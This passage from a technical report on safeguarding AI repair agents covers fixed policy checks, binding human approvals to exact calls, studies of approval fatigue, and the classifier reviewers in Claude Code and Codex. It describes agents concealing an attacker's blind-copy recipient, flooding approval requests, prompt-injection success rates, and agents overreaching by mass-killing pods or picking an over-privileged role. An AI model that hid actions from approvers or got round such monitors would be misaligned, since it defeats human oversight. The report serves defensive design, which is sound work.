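The compiled checks took about 3 microseconds per verdict. The difference in tasks completed was not significant, but with 50 tasks the comparison could miss a moderate difference, and it doesn't cover how many violations each method stopped. If the verifier accounts for all the extra time, it added about 11 seconds per decision. The shop could wait that long before a restart that takes a minute, so for infrastructure the repeatable verdict is a better reason to choose a fixed check than its speed. NOMOS is proprietary, and Yu and colleagues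 published the rules but not the compiler, so outsiders can't repeat the compilation.

Another test of compiled checks had worse results. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, tested a different set, ToolGuard, on the 50 airline tasks with GPT 5.4. ToolGuard raised success from 86.5 to 96.9 per cent on tasks where the agent should refuse the customer, but lowered it from 43.3 to 21.2 per cent on tasks where the agent should make a permitted change, so overall success fell from 64.0 to 57.5 per cent. Kang and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but the pattern fits the baggage check, since checks that stop forbidden changes can also stop permitted ones.

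### From bookings to servers

All these experiments concern customer service, so applying their results to infrastructure is an inference. It is reasonable for tools that, like the airline's, carry out any valid request, as Railway's API did when it deleted PocketOS's volume. But a change to one server can affect services that no rule mentions. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) found in records from Alibaba that restarting one service affected a median of eight services, and 177 in the worst case.

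Bindschaedler also ran one of the few direct tests on infrastructure. Agents using GPT-4 repaired deliberate faults in a small social network built for experiments. A repair counted as harmful if it made response times or errors more than 10 per cent worse for more than 30 seconds. With unrestricted commands, agents caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents. With seven permitted actions and a fixed check on each plan, they caused harm in none of 30, though the true rate could still be as high as 12 per cent. The test changed the tools and added the check at the same time, so it can't show how much the check contributed.

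In Bindschaedler's simulations, which assumed that faults spread widely, the same restrictions reduced the share of incidents that ended in harm from 77 to 24 per cent. In the incidents that still ended in harm, every action had passed the check, as the shop's first restart did.

A fixed check can detect some unwise actions from the system's state. *OpenKedge* (2026) describes a simulated agent that asked to shut down a machine it believed was unused. The gate looked up the machine's connections, found that other services depended on it and rejected the call.

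A check can even test part of a diagnosis. In *ARBITER*, Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026) built a gate for Kubernetes that reads request traces, which record how long each service took to answer. If the traces show that the delay is in a service behind the front page, the gate rejects an agent's request to give the front page more capacity. A similar check at the shop could have compared the 3:47 restart request with the traces, found the delay in the database and sent the request to an engineer.

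ARBITER also reads limits such as maintenance windows and the number of repairs in progress just before it makes a change. When Habibi and Leon-Garcia replayed 78 model proposals through its basic checks, 77 passed. The rejected proposal was for three extra copies of a program where the limit was one. The checks tested whether a proposal stayed within the limits, and the researchers had to judge separately whether it was the right repair.

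### Sorting the rules

Before writing a check, a team can ask whether the condition can be read from the call and the system state or depends on what someone intended. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on automatic review of agents' records, recommends explicitly separating the two, so that code handles the rules a machine can check and a model handles those that need judgement.

| Condition at the shop | Where the answer is | What can decide it |
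|---|---|---|
| No web server has restarted in 30 minutes | The gate's own log | A fixed check |
| The release changed nothing in the database | The release record, if it is reliable | A fixed check |
| An engineer approved this exact call | The approval record | A fixed check |
| Nobody needs this volume | Partly in its connections and recent use | A fixed check can reject, but a person must confirm |
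| The new role is what the engineer meant to grant | In the engineer's head | A person |

A condition sometimes seems to depend on intention only because the recorded state is incomplete. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes the kind of verifier that Yu and colleagues rebuilt, argues formally that if two identical calls need different verdicts because of what happened earlier, a check that can't read the history must get some of them wrong. Recording the history as state fixes this. NOMOS handles approval this way, with a rule requiring the customer's confirmation that produced 61 per cent of the airline refusals. The check looks for a recorded confirmation that the agent hasn't already used, so it doesn't need to work out what the customer wanted.

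Recording an intention works less well when nobody has stated it. Yu and colleagues tried a rule that let an agent act only on people, channels and addresses that the user had named. On a set of workplace messaging tasks, the rule cut the success rate of prompt injections from 70.5 per cent to zero, but it also cut the completion rate of ordinary tasks from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent. A user who asks for "the article Bob posted" hasn't named its address, so the rule blocks that link just as it blocks one planted by an attacker.

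The shop's agent would have the same problem, since it usually identifies the failing server from the logs. Requiring an engineer to name the server first would stop most night-time repairs.

When a condition needs judgement, a fixed check can include a narrow question for a model to answer. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), code computes whatever the records can settle, a model answers the remaining yes-or-no questions, and a fixed formula combines the model's answers into a verdict. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must summarise a document and email the summary to Alice. Code checks that the agent sends one email, to Alice's address, and a model judges whether the summary is faithful to the document. The model can block an email that passes the code's checks, but it can't approve one that fails them. If an attacker fools the model, Alice may get a bad summary, but the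 agent still can't send the email to anyone else.

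## Asking a person to approve

A fixed check can confirm that a release changed nothing in the shop's database, but it can't determine whether rolling the release back is the right repair. Under the shop's policy, the engineer on call decides that, and also whether to approve added columns, changes to web-1 and anything the rules don't cover. She has other work to do, and she can judge only what the request shows her.

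### What the request contains

Suppose checkout starts failing a few minutes after a release, and the agent proposes a rollback. A sound request could look like this:

| Part | The shop's request |
|---|---|
| Exact command | `release rollback --service web --from 214 --to 213` |
| Target | The web service, on all six servers |
| Environment | Production |
| Expected effect | Release 213 replaces 214; servers restart one at a time, for about four minutes |
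| Evidence | Checkout errors rose from 0.2 to 9 per cent at 14:05, three minutes after release 214 (link to the graph) |
| Way back | Release 214 again; the release record lists no database change |
| If nobody approves by 14:25 | The request expires and release 214 stays |

Elastic, which sells log-search software, recommends much the same contents in *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*. It adds that a proposal isn't specific enough if the reviewer has to type in a server's name or a setting.

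Most products show much less. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt is a raw command on a single line, and some prompts describe the command only as "this action". Even when the prompt shows the exact command, the engineer may not be able to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports analysed in that paper. In 80 of those 105, users had switched the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

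Microsoft's sample request for its Azure agent names the application, gives high memory use as the cause, proposes a restart and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. That is enough to approve a restart, but an engineer deciding on a rollback would also want the supporting measurements and how to undo the change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from the action.

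The shop's gate should fill in the command, target and environment from the tool call itself. If the agent fills them in, it will describe the call wrongly when it has misread its task or followed planted instructions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address and leaves it out of its description. Acting as approvers, 15 language models all approved the request when they saw the agent's description, and all refused when a trusted program built the request from the call and listed both recipients.

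No people took part in that test, so it doesn't show how often an engineer would notice the second address. But nobody could have noticed it in the agent's version. The agent can still add an explanation, as long as the request labels it as the agent's own.

### Binding the approval to one call

European payment rules tie the code that approves a payment to the amount and the payee, and a change to either makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. The gate writes the proposed call in a standard form, Δ, which includes the tool, its arguments, the session and the expiry time. It then computes a fingerprint, *h*(Δ), using a function whose output changes if any character of the input does. The engineer approves that fingerprint. Before the gate runs a call Δ′, it checks that

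*h*(Δ′) = *h*(Δ)

and that the approval has neither expired nor been used. The standard form is needed because the same arguments in a different order would otherwise produce a different fingerprint. It is safer still for the gate to store the call that the engineer saw and run the stored copy, whatever the agent sends afterwards.

Libraries for building agents often don't ensure that only the approved call runs. Kodathala and colleagues could test this for eight approval mechanisms. Three ran only the approved call, one did so unless somebody altered its database, and four let another party or program change the arguments after approval. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state of the run let one approval trigger the action twice. A team can close some of these gaps in its own code, but the library's pause for approval is not enough by default.

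An approval can stop making sense even if the fingerprint still matches. Suppose the engineer approves the rollback at 14:10, and a colleague publishes release 215 at 14:12. The command hasn't changed, but it would now discard the colleague's work too. The shop's command therefore specifies which release to replace, and the release tool rejects the command if a different release is live.

The gate should also repeat its other checks after a person approves an action. In the system that *Right to History* (2026) describes, an approved action goes through the whole sequence of checks again, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a check made just before a payment request leaves a web browser. The check compares the request's recipient and amount with the approved ones, and any difference stops the payment and brings back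 the approval request.

A failed call should also use up its approval, as it does in *Agenra*, so that a retry needs a new request. The engineer has to click a second time, but after a timeout the first attempt may have succeeded, and she can check before approving another.

Teams often have to set the expiry for approval requests themselves. Elastic's approval step waits indefinitely by default, and its example limits the whole run to 30 minutes. Elastic suggests minutes for moving traffic during an outage and hours for planned maintenance. The shop uses 15 minutes for repairs because evidence about a failing checkout is soon out of date.

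### Who may answer

The approver's answer needs to be checked against an allowlist too. The shop's gate accepts only "approve" or "reject", and only from listed people who have logged in. It treats anything else as a rejection. If the engineer writes "yes, but only on web-3", the gate rejects the call and the agent has to send a new request for web-3. If the gate accepted free-form replies, a program would have to interpret what she had agreed to and might get it wrong.

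An unanswered approval request also counts as a rejection. Elastic warns teams not to "convert silence into approval", and *Right to History* treats a timeout as a rejection. If an agent could act after 15 minutes without an answer, it would in effect be in auto mode whenever the engineer was asleep.

The approval record should take the approver's name from the login. Elastic's sample workflow has a good form, with a required yes-or-no field and optional notes. But its sample Slack message puts the notes after "Approved by", so whatever the reviewer typed would appear where the name should be.

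The agent must not be able to answer its own approval request. A "reply yes to continue" prompt in the agent's chat doesn't meet this requirement, because anyone who can write in the chat can answer, possibly including the agent. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team exercise in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner. The shop's engineers therefore answer on a separate page with its own login, on a machine the agent can't reach.

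Azure's agent has a built-in list of approvers, which Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* sets out as four roles.

| Azure role | Can ask the agent to act | Can approve |
|---|---|---|
| SRE Agent Reader | No | No |
| SRE Agent Standard User | Yes | No |
| SRE Agent Author | No, but can write response plans | No |
| SRE Agent Administrator | Yes | Yes |

Azure enforces the roles on its servers. The web portal may let a Standard User press a button for an operation her role doesn't allow, but the server then rejects the request.

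Microsoft recommends the Standard User role for first responders, so the engineer who answers the 3:47 alert may be unable to approve the repair. The company then has to wake an Administrator or give the engineer that role. Azure has no built-in role that grants only the right to approve, and an Administrator can also change the agent's settings, manage its connections to other systems and delete its resources.

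Azure's roles don't guarantee that a second person reviews an action, since an Administrator can both request and approve actions. A company that wants peer review like that introduced by Amazon after the Kiro incident needs a rule that people can't approve their own requests. The list of approvers can also grow by accident. Azure makes whoever creates the agent an Administrator, and it offers the role to anyone who owns the resource but has no role in the agent yet. The agent's own account should never be on the list, but an agent that can assign roles might be able to add it.

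### When the agent borrows the approver's permissions

Azure's approvers can also lend the agent their own permissions when its managed identity lacks them, which Microsoft calls the on-behalf-of flow.

This fallback can move an action from suggest mode to approve mode. The shop put role grants in suggest mode and left that permission out of the agent's credential, but in Azure, an Administrator who is allowed to grant roles could supply it with one click. A deny rule for role assignments should still block the role grant, so the shop needs that rule as well as the narrow credential.

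The fallback also means that one click in a deep investigation covers later operations the Administrator hasn't seen. According to Microsoft's page on agent permissions, Azure stores her encrypted token on the approval record and reuses it. According to Microsoft's page on the agent's security, the credentials aren't cached after completion. Both can be true if "completion" means the end of the task. The pages also use different names for the button, "Grant permissions" and "Approve action", so an Administrator shouldn't rely on the label to know whose permissions the agent will use.

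If the shop's approvers answer from accounts with few permissions of their own, a careless click exposes less.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic tested human approval before it made Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews most of the agent's actions, the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

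Anthropic reports that testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
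| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the classifier and a person, 110 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed would still have passed. Adding the person would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught 6 of the 116, but would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on these commands as they did overall. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

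Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to justify the new default. The testers weren't guarding their own systems, and nothing valuable could break in the test environment, so they had less reason to read a command than an engineer who could lose her company's orders. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how often either side of this comparison would have blocked acceptable commands.

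Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different testers. People who click without reading get through more prompts, so they may make up a larger share of the testers who reached 50. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

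People did better in a smaller independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those 7 and let 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions run. They spent about 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each.

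Yan's prompts described everyday actions in plain language, and more than a third of them should have been refused. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many routine ones, which is closer to what an engineer experiences. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

Yan's participants did no better with fewer prompts. In a second group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions, all of them necessary, and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. That group blocked 53.9 per cent of those 7, slightly less than the group with 18 prompts. The difference is small for groups of 44 and 34 people, and a session of about 11 minutes may be too short for fatigue to set in.

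A third group wrote standing rules before the day began and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An ask rule only postpones the decision, and when the agent later asked about actions that went too far, these participants approved 133 of 199. Yan assigned some later recruits directly to this group, so the comparison with the other groups isn't fully randomized.

People also respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust, so a long run of approvals is weak evidence that an action is safe.

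Despite its study's results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The advice is reasonable if such changes are rare and the reviewer knows the system, but the study tested neither condition.

### Single prompts and plans

Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of requests to run a single action and 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. This difference does not necessarily mean that people review plans more carefully, or that the shop should ask its engineers to approve plans instead of single actions.

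The two percentages don't show that plan review is more accurate. If only 3 per cent of the single actions were unacceptable, a perfect reviewer would reject 3 per cent of them. A reviewer who rejected 3 per cent at random would have the same rejection rate but miss almost all the unacceptable ones. Measuring accuracy would require a set of plans and commands that somebody had already judged good or bad, as in the 1,053-tester study. Anthropic reports no such test for plans.

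People also reject plans for reasons other than safety. A programmer may turn down a safe plan because she prefers a different design or has just remembered another requirement, but few people have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder.

Plans give the reviewer more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts plans and previews of file changes among the most informative things a product can show. But an approved plan such as "restore checkout by returning to the previous release" doesn't specify the command, the servers or the release number. At the shop, an engineer can approve the plan to settle the approach, but the gate still requires approval of the exact rollback call when the agent makes it.

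### Asking after untrusted data, and capping the requests

A gate can also ask for approval more often when an attacker is more likely to be influencing the agent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) simulates such a gate. The gate marks a session as tainted once the agent has read outside material, such as a web page or an email. Each tool has a severity, from 3 for writing a file to 9 for changing a configuration, and sending out confidential data counts as 10. Calls of severity 8 or more always need approval, and in a tainted session the threshold drops to 3.

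The reviewer in the simulation is a formula. The chance that this reviewer catches a harmful call is

*c* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*

Here *L* is the average number of harmless approval requests per task, and *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the requests already made in the same episode. With one harmless request per task, the reviewer catches 63 per cent of harmful calls at first and about 30 per cent after ten requests.

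Aljumaily and colleagues then assumed the worst case, a model that always obeys the attacker and keeps trying. The fixed check in the table limits the agent to calls its task needs.

| Arrangement | Attacks that achieved a severe action | Average harm, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed check alone | 0% | 0.69 |
| Fixed check, approval by severity only | 0% | 0.69 |
| Fixed check, approval also after untrusted data | 0% | 0.26 |
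| Approval without a fixed check | 100% | 10.00 |
| The same, at most 8 requests | 97.8% | 9.80 |
| The same, at most 2 requests | 37.4% | 4.40 |
| The same, at most 1 request | 17.3% | 2.25 |

Asking a person to approve severe calls added nothing, because the fixed check had already blocked them all. Asking for approval after the agent had read untrusted data did help, because the reviewer then saw calls that the rules allowed but whose content could be harmful, such as a false report.

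Without a fixed check, the reviewer failed because the attacker could keep asking. Even a reviewer who never tires and catches nine in ten harmful calls has about a 90 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²²) of missing at least one of 22. An approval budget limits the attacker's attempts by refusing every request after a set number. However, a budget of one request lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 99.5 to 95.4 per cent.

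The paper's numbers depend on a formula that nobody has fitted to real reviewers, and Aljumaily and colleagues never ran the approval step against a real model. The conclusion about repeated requests is more reliable because it holds for any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes. Few products protect against repeated requests. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on approval requests in any of the seven mechanisms they could measure, and in five of them the model could raise 20 requests at once in a single turn. Their own gateway limits requests, but floods of requests still succeeded against it 45 to 60 per cent of the time, again with a simulated reviewer.

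The shop allows three approval requests per incident. After the third, the gate blocks further changes and pages the engineer to take over. The page is necessary because an attacker who can plant text in the logs could deliberately use up the three requests to prevent a real repair.

### The shop's load at 40 requests a day

Suppose the shop's agent requests 40 changes a day. The first policy requires a person to approve every change, while the second, which is the shop's own, requires approval for only some. The numbers are invented.

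| Requested change | Requests a day | Approvals, first policy | Approvals, shop's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a server other than web-1 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Restart web-1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set the number of servers from 4 to 12 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Set it outside that range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Roll back a release | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add a column | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anything not listed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 8 |

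At two minutes per request, the first policy takes 80 minutes of review a day and the second takes 16. The interruptions probably matter more than the total time. If the requests arrive evenly around the clock, the first policy interrupts somebody every 36 minutes and the second every three hours.

The second policy also lets 32 changes a day run without a person's approval. Over a 30-day month, 240 requests go to an engineer and 960 don't. Suppose six of the 1,200 are harmful, four of them among the 240. An engineer who reviews everything and catches 10 per cent of harmful changes stops 0.6 a month on average. Under the second policy, she has to catch 15 per cent of the four to stop as many. Neither experiment shows that a shorter queue would improve her catch rate that much. The stronger reason for the policy is that the two harmful changes she no longer sees are restarts or small changes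 in capacity, which do little damage when they go wrong.

Requiring approval whenever the agent has read untrusted data would undo most of the reduction in approval requests. The shop's logs contain text that visitors supply, such as the addresses of pages they request, and the agent reads logs before most repairs. If it read them before 29 of the 32 unreviewed changes, engineers would receive 37 approval requests a day instead of 8. The agent could instead decide on restarts from measurements such as memory use, which visitors can't fill with instructions. If it then read logs before only 8 of the 32 changes, engineers would receive 16 approval requests a day.

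If a third of the shop's 8 daily requests arrive at night, the engineer on call gets two or three a night. A request to add a column can usually wait, so the gate sets it to expire at noon the next day and sends it to the day team without waking her.

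## Letting a second model review actions

Under the shop's policy, engineers answer eight approval requests each day, and another 32 changes a day pass only fixed checks. A second language model could review either group. It can compare a command with what a person asked for, which code rarely can. In Anthropic's test, a reviewing model caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic and OpenAI each offer such a reviewer with their coding agents and have published its design and some of its error rates.

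### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* set out the design. A tool call goes through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code applies its deny rules, then its ask rules.
2. Calls that only read or search files run at once, as do edits inside the project folder and calls that match a narrow allow rule.
3. A model called the classifier gives a one-word answer on whether to block the call. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
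4. If the answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.

Most calls pass at step 3, so the slow reasoning is needed for only a few.

Claude Code ignores very broad allow rules in this mode because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules can't be complete. Narrow rules still apply and can let through a destructive argument that their author didn't foresee. The `classifyAllShell` setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which delays each one.

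The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md. Claude Code withholds the agent's own messages so that the agent can't argue for its command. It also withholds tool output, where an attacker could have planted text. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught fewer of the actions that went beyond a user's request when it also read the agent's messages and tool output. It had the lowest miss rate when it read only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

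Withholding the outputs matters more for repairs than for coding. If the shop's agent asks to restart web-3, the classifier receives the command but not the memory readings that prompted it, so it can judge whether an engineer asked for a restart but not whether the diagnosis is right. At 3:47 a.m. there may be no message from an engineer, only the standing instructions that the alert triggered.

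A separate probe scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if the text looks like a planted instruction. By August, Anthropic had also given the classifier some context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard uncommitted work.

### What a user's request can override

The classifier applies four kinds of rule, all written in ordinary prose. Anthropic documents their order:

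| Rule | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Blocks the call whatever the user asked for | Sending code or secrets to an outside destination |
| Soft deny | Blocks the call unless an exception or an explicit request covers it | Deploying to production |
| Allow | Makes an exception to a soft deny | Installing a package the project already lists |
| Explicit request | Lifts any remaining soft deny | The user has described this exact action |

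If an engineer writes "checkout is failing, can we fix this?" and the agent proposes a rollback, the classifier should block it because Anthropic's template treats her words as a question. If she writes "roll back the web service from release 214 to 213", she has described the exact action, and the classifier may let it run without asking her again. A team that wants a separate approval for rollbacks needs an ask rule.

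The classifier also needs a definition of production. By default, it treats any host or namespace with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. The shop's namespace is called `shop`, so someone would have to add it in the settings. Administrators can also list infrastructure that the agent may change or destroy only when a user names the change.

Adding a rule to these settings can accidentally remove others. If an administrator writes a list of soft denies without the entry `"$defaults"`, the list replaces every built-in soft deny, including the one for production deployments. A developer's own allow entry can also override an organization's soft deny.

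The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve an action covered by a hard deny rule. The only built-in rule of this kind covers sending data outside. A user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command herself. But the classifier is a language model interpreting a rule written in prose, so it may misapply it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule in centrally managed settings, which takes effect before the classifier receives the call.

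When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, no user is there to answer, so the program stops. An operations team would need to set up an alert that pages someone when this happens, or a repair could end halfway without anyone knowing.

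### The first error rates

Anthropic's March figures show how much the second look changes.

| Test | Measure | Quick answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | False block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

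The reasoning stage removes about 95 per cent of the false blocks, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the quick answer had stopped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

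With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The figures are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says the default has since moved to Claude Sonnet 5, so the rates may now be higher or lower than those published.

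### Sessions, red-teaming and two near misses

Anthropic's August announcement added evidence from real use. In May and June 2026, the company took coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Under Claude Code's auto mode, the figure was 2.4 per cent.

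Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he switches out of Claude Code's auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many engineers do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, and the gap would appear even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

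The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag minor problems more readily in one mode, a smaller share of that mode's flagged sessions will be serious, even if the mode is no safer. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions there were or how the model's grades compare with human grades.

In a more direct test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more context. Apollo retested the classifier on the first set of attacks and a second set that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

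Some of that improvement could come from tuning on the shared attacks. On the unseen set, the stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2 per cent of those it had caught before. If the earlier miss rate on that set was also 12 per cent, the new one would be about 8 per cent, so most of the gain seems to carry over to unseen attacks. Because Apollo wrote the attacks to find weaknesses, the 7 per cent miss rate is a poor guide to how often the classifier misses an agent's ordinary mistakes.

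Two of the cases Anthropic reports from its own offices concern infrastructure. In one, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the smallest units that Kubernetes runs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In the other, a user wanted read-only access to billing, but Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier flagged the mismatch.

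A fixed limit on how many pods one command may affect would also have prevented the mass kill. The billing case is a better use of a model, because code can't compare a role with someone's written request for less access. Anthropic picked both cases because the classifier worked, so they don't help estimate how often it fails.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's reviewer judges fewer of the agent's actions because it receives only requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as a blocked network connection or an edit outside the permitted folders. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and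 asked the user.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | Most shell commands and outside tools that no rule has settled | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it reads | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and their outputs |
| When it gives up | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |
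| What happens then | Claude Code asks the user, or ends an unattended run | Codex interrupts the turn |

The two companies made opposite choices about tool outputs. OpenAI's reviewer can read the error log behind a proposed repair and run its own read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. This access gives the reviewer a better chance of spotting a wrong diagnosis, but also exposes it to any instructions an attacker has planted in the log.

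A user can overrule the reviewer for one retry of the exact action it denied. The retry still goes through review, and the reviewer may refuse again if OpenAI's or the company's policy forbids users from overriding that kind of denial.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review, then running on GPT-5.4, refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task. It refused 99.3 per cent of prompt injections in three categories, but the rate fell to 90.2 per cent when they added categories such as destructive deletion. They say most of the extra misses weren't serious.

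To test usability, they took real requests that users had approved and found that the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of them. Users approve dangerous commands too, so some of the other 0.9 per cent may have been correct refusals, and that figure should not be read as a false block rate. Teams also can't compare the 90.3 per cent with Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate, because each company wrote its own test.

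OpenAI's design depends heavily on where the sandbox boundary lies. If an engineer at the shop writes a rule that lets the cloud provider's command line run outside the sandbox, Codex can use it to delete a volume without review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". They also warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

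### The prompt-injection comparison

Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against prompt injection. The testers used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. They ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts, and counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or data theft.

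| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full access mode | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents the zero as a result for Claude Code's auto mode, but the models resisted nearly every attack without it, so the classifier and the probe had almost nothing to stop. If the 0.09 per cent covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, it amounts to 2 successful attacks in 2,160. By the same arithmetic, 137 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without Auto-review and 42 succeeded with it, a reduction of about 70 per cent. The comparison is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's reviewer helps than that Anthropic's does, even though Claude Code had the better results overall.

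All the products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which lacked the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model. Ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, so it is safer to count the 720 runs as 72 trials. Even with no successes in 72 trials, up to about 4 per cent of similar scenarios could still work.

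Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before the results were published. Claude Code has also changed since the test. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) checked version 2.1.322 on 12 November, more than a hundred version numbers after the one tested.

Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, responded that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem. Rehberger, a security researcher, then reported hijacking Claude Code in auto mode. He argued that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and control over outgoing connections, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The shop already has that boundary, since its agent's machine can connect to the tool server but not to the cloud provider.

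### Whether reviewers respond to authorisation

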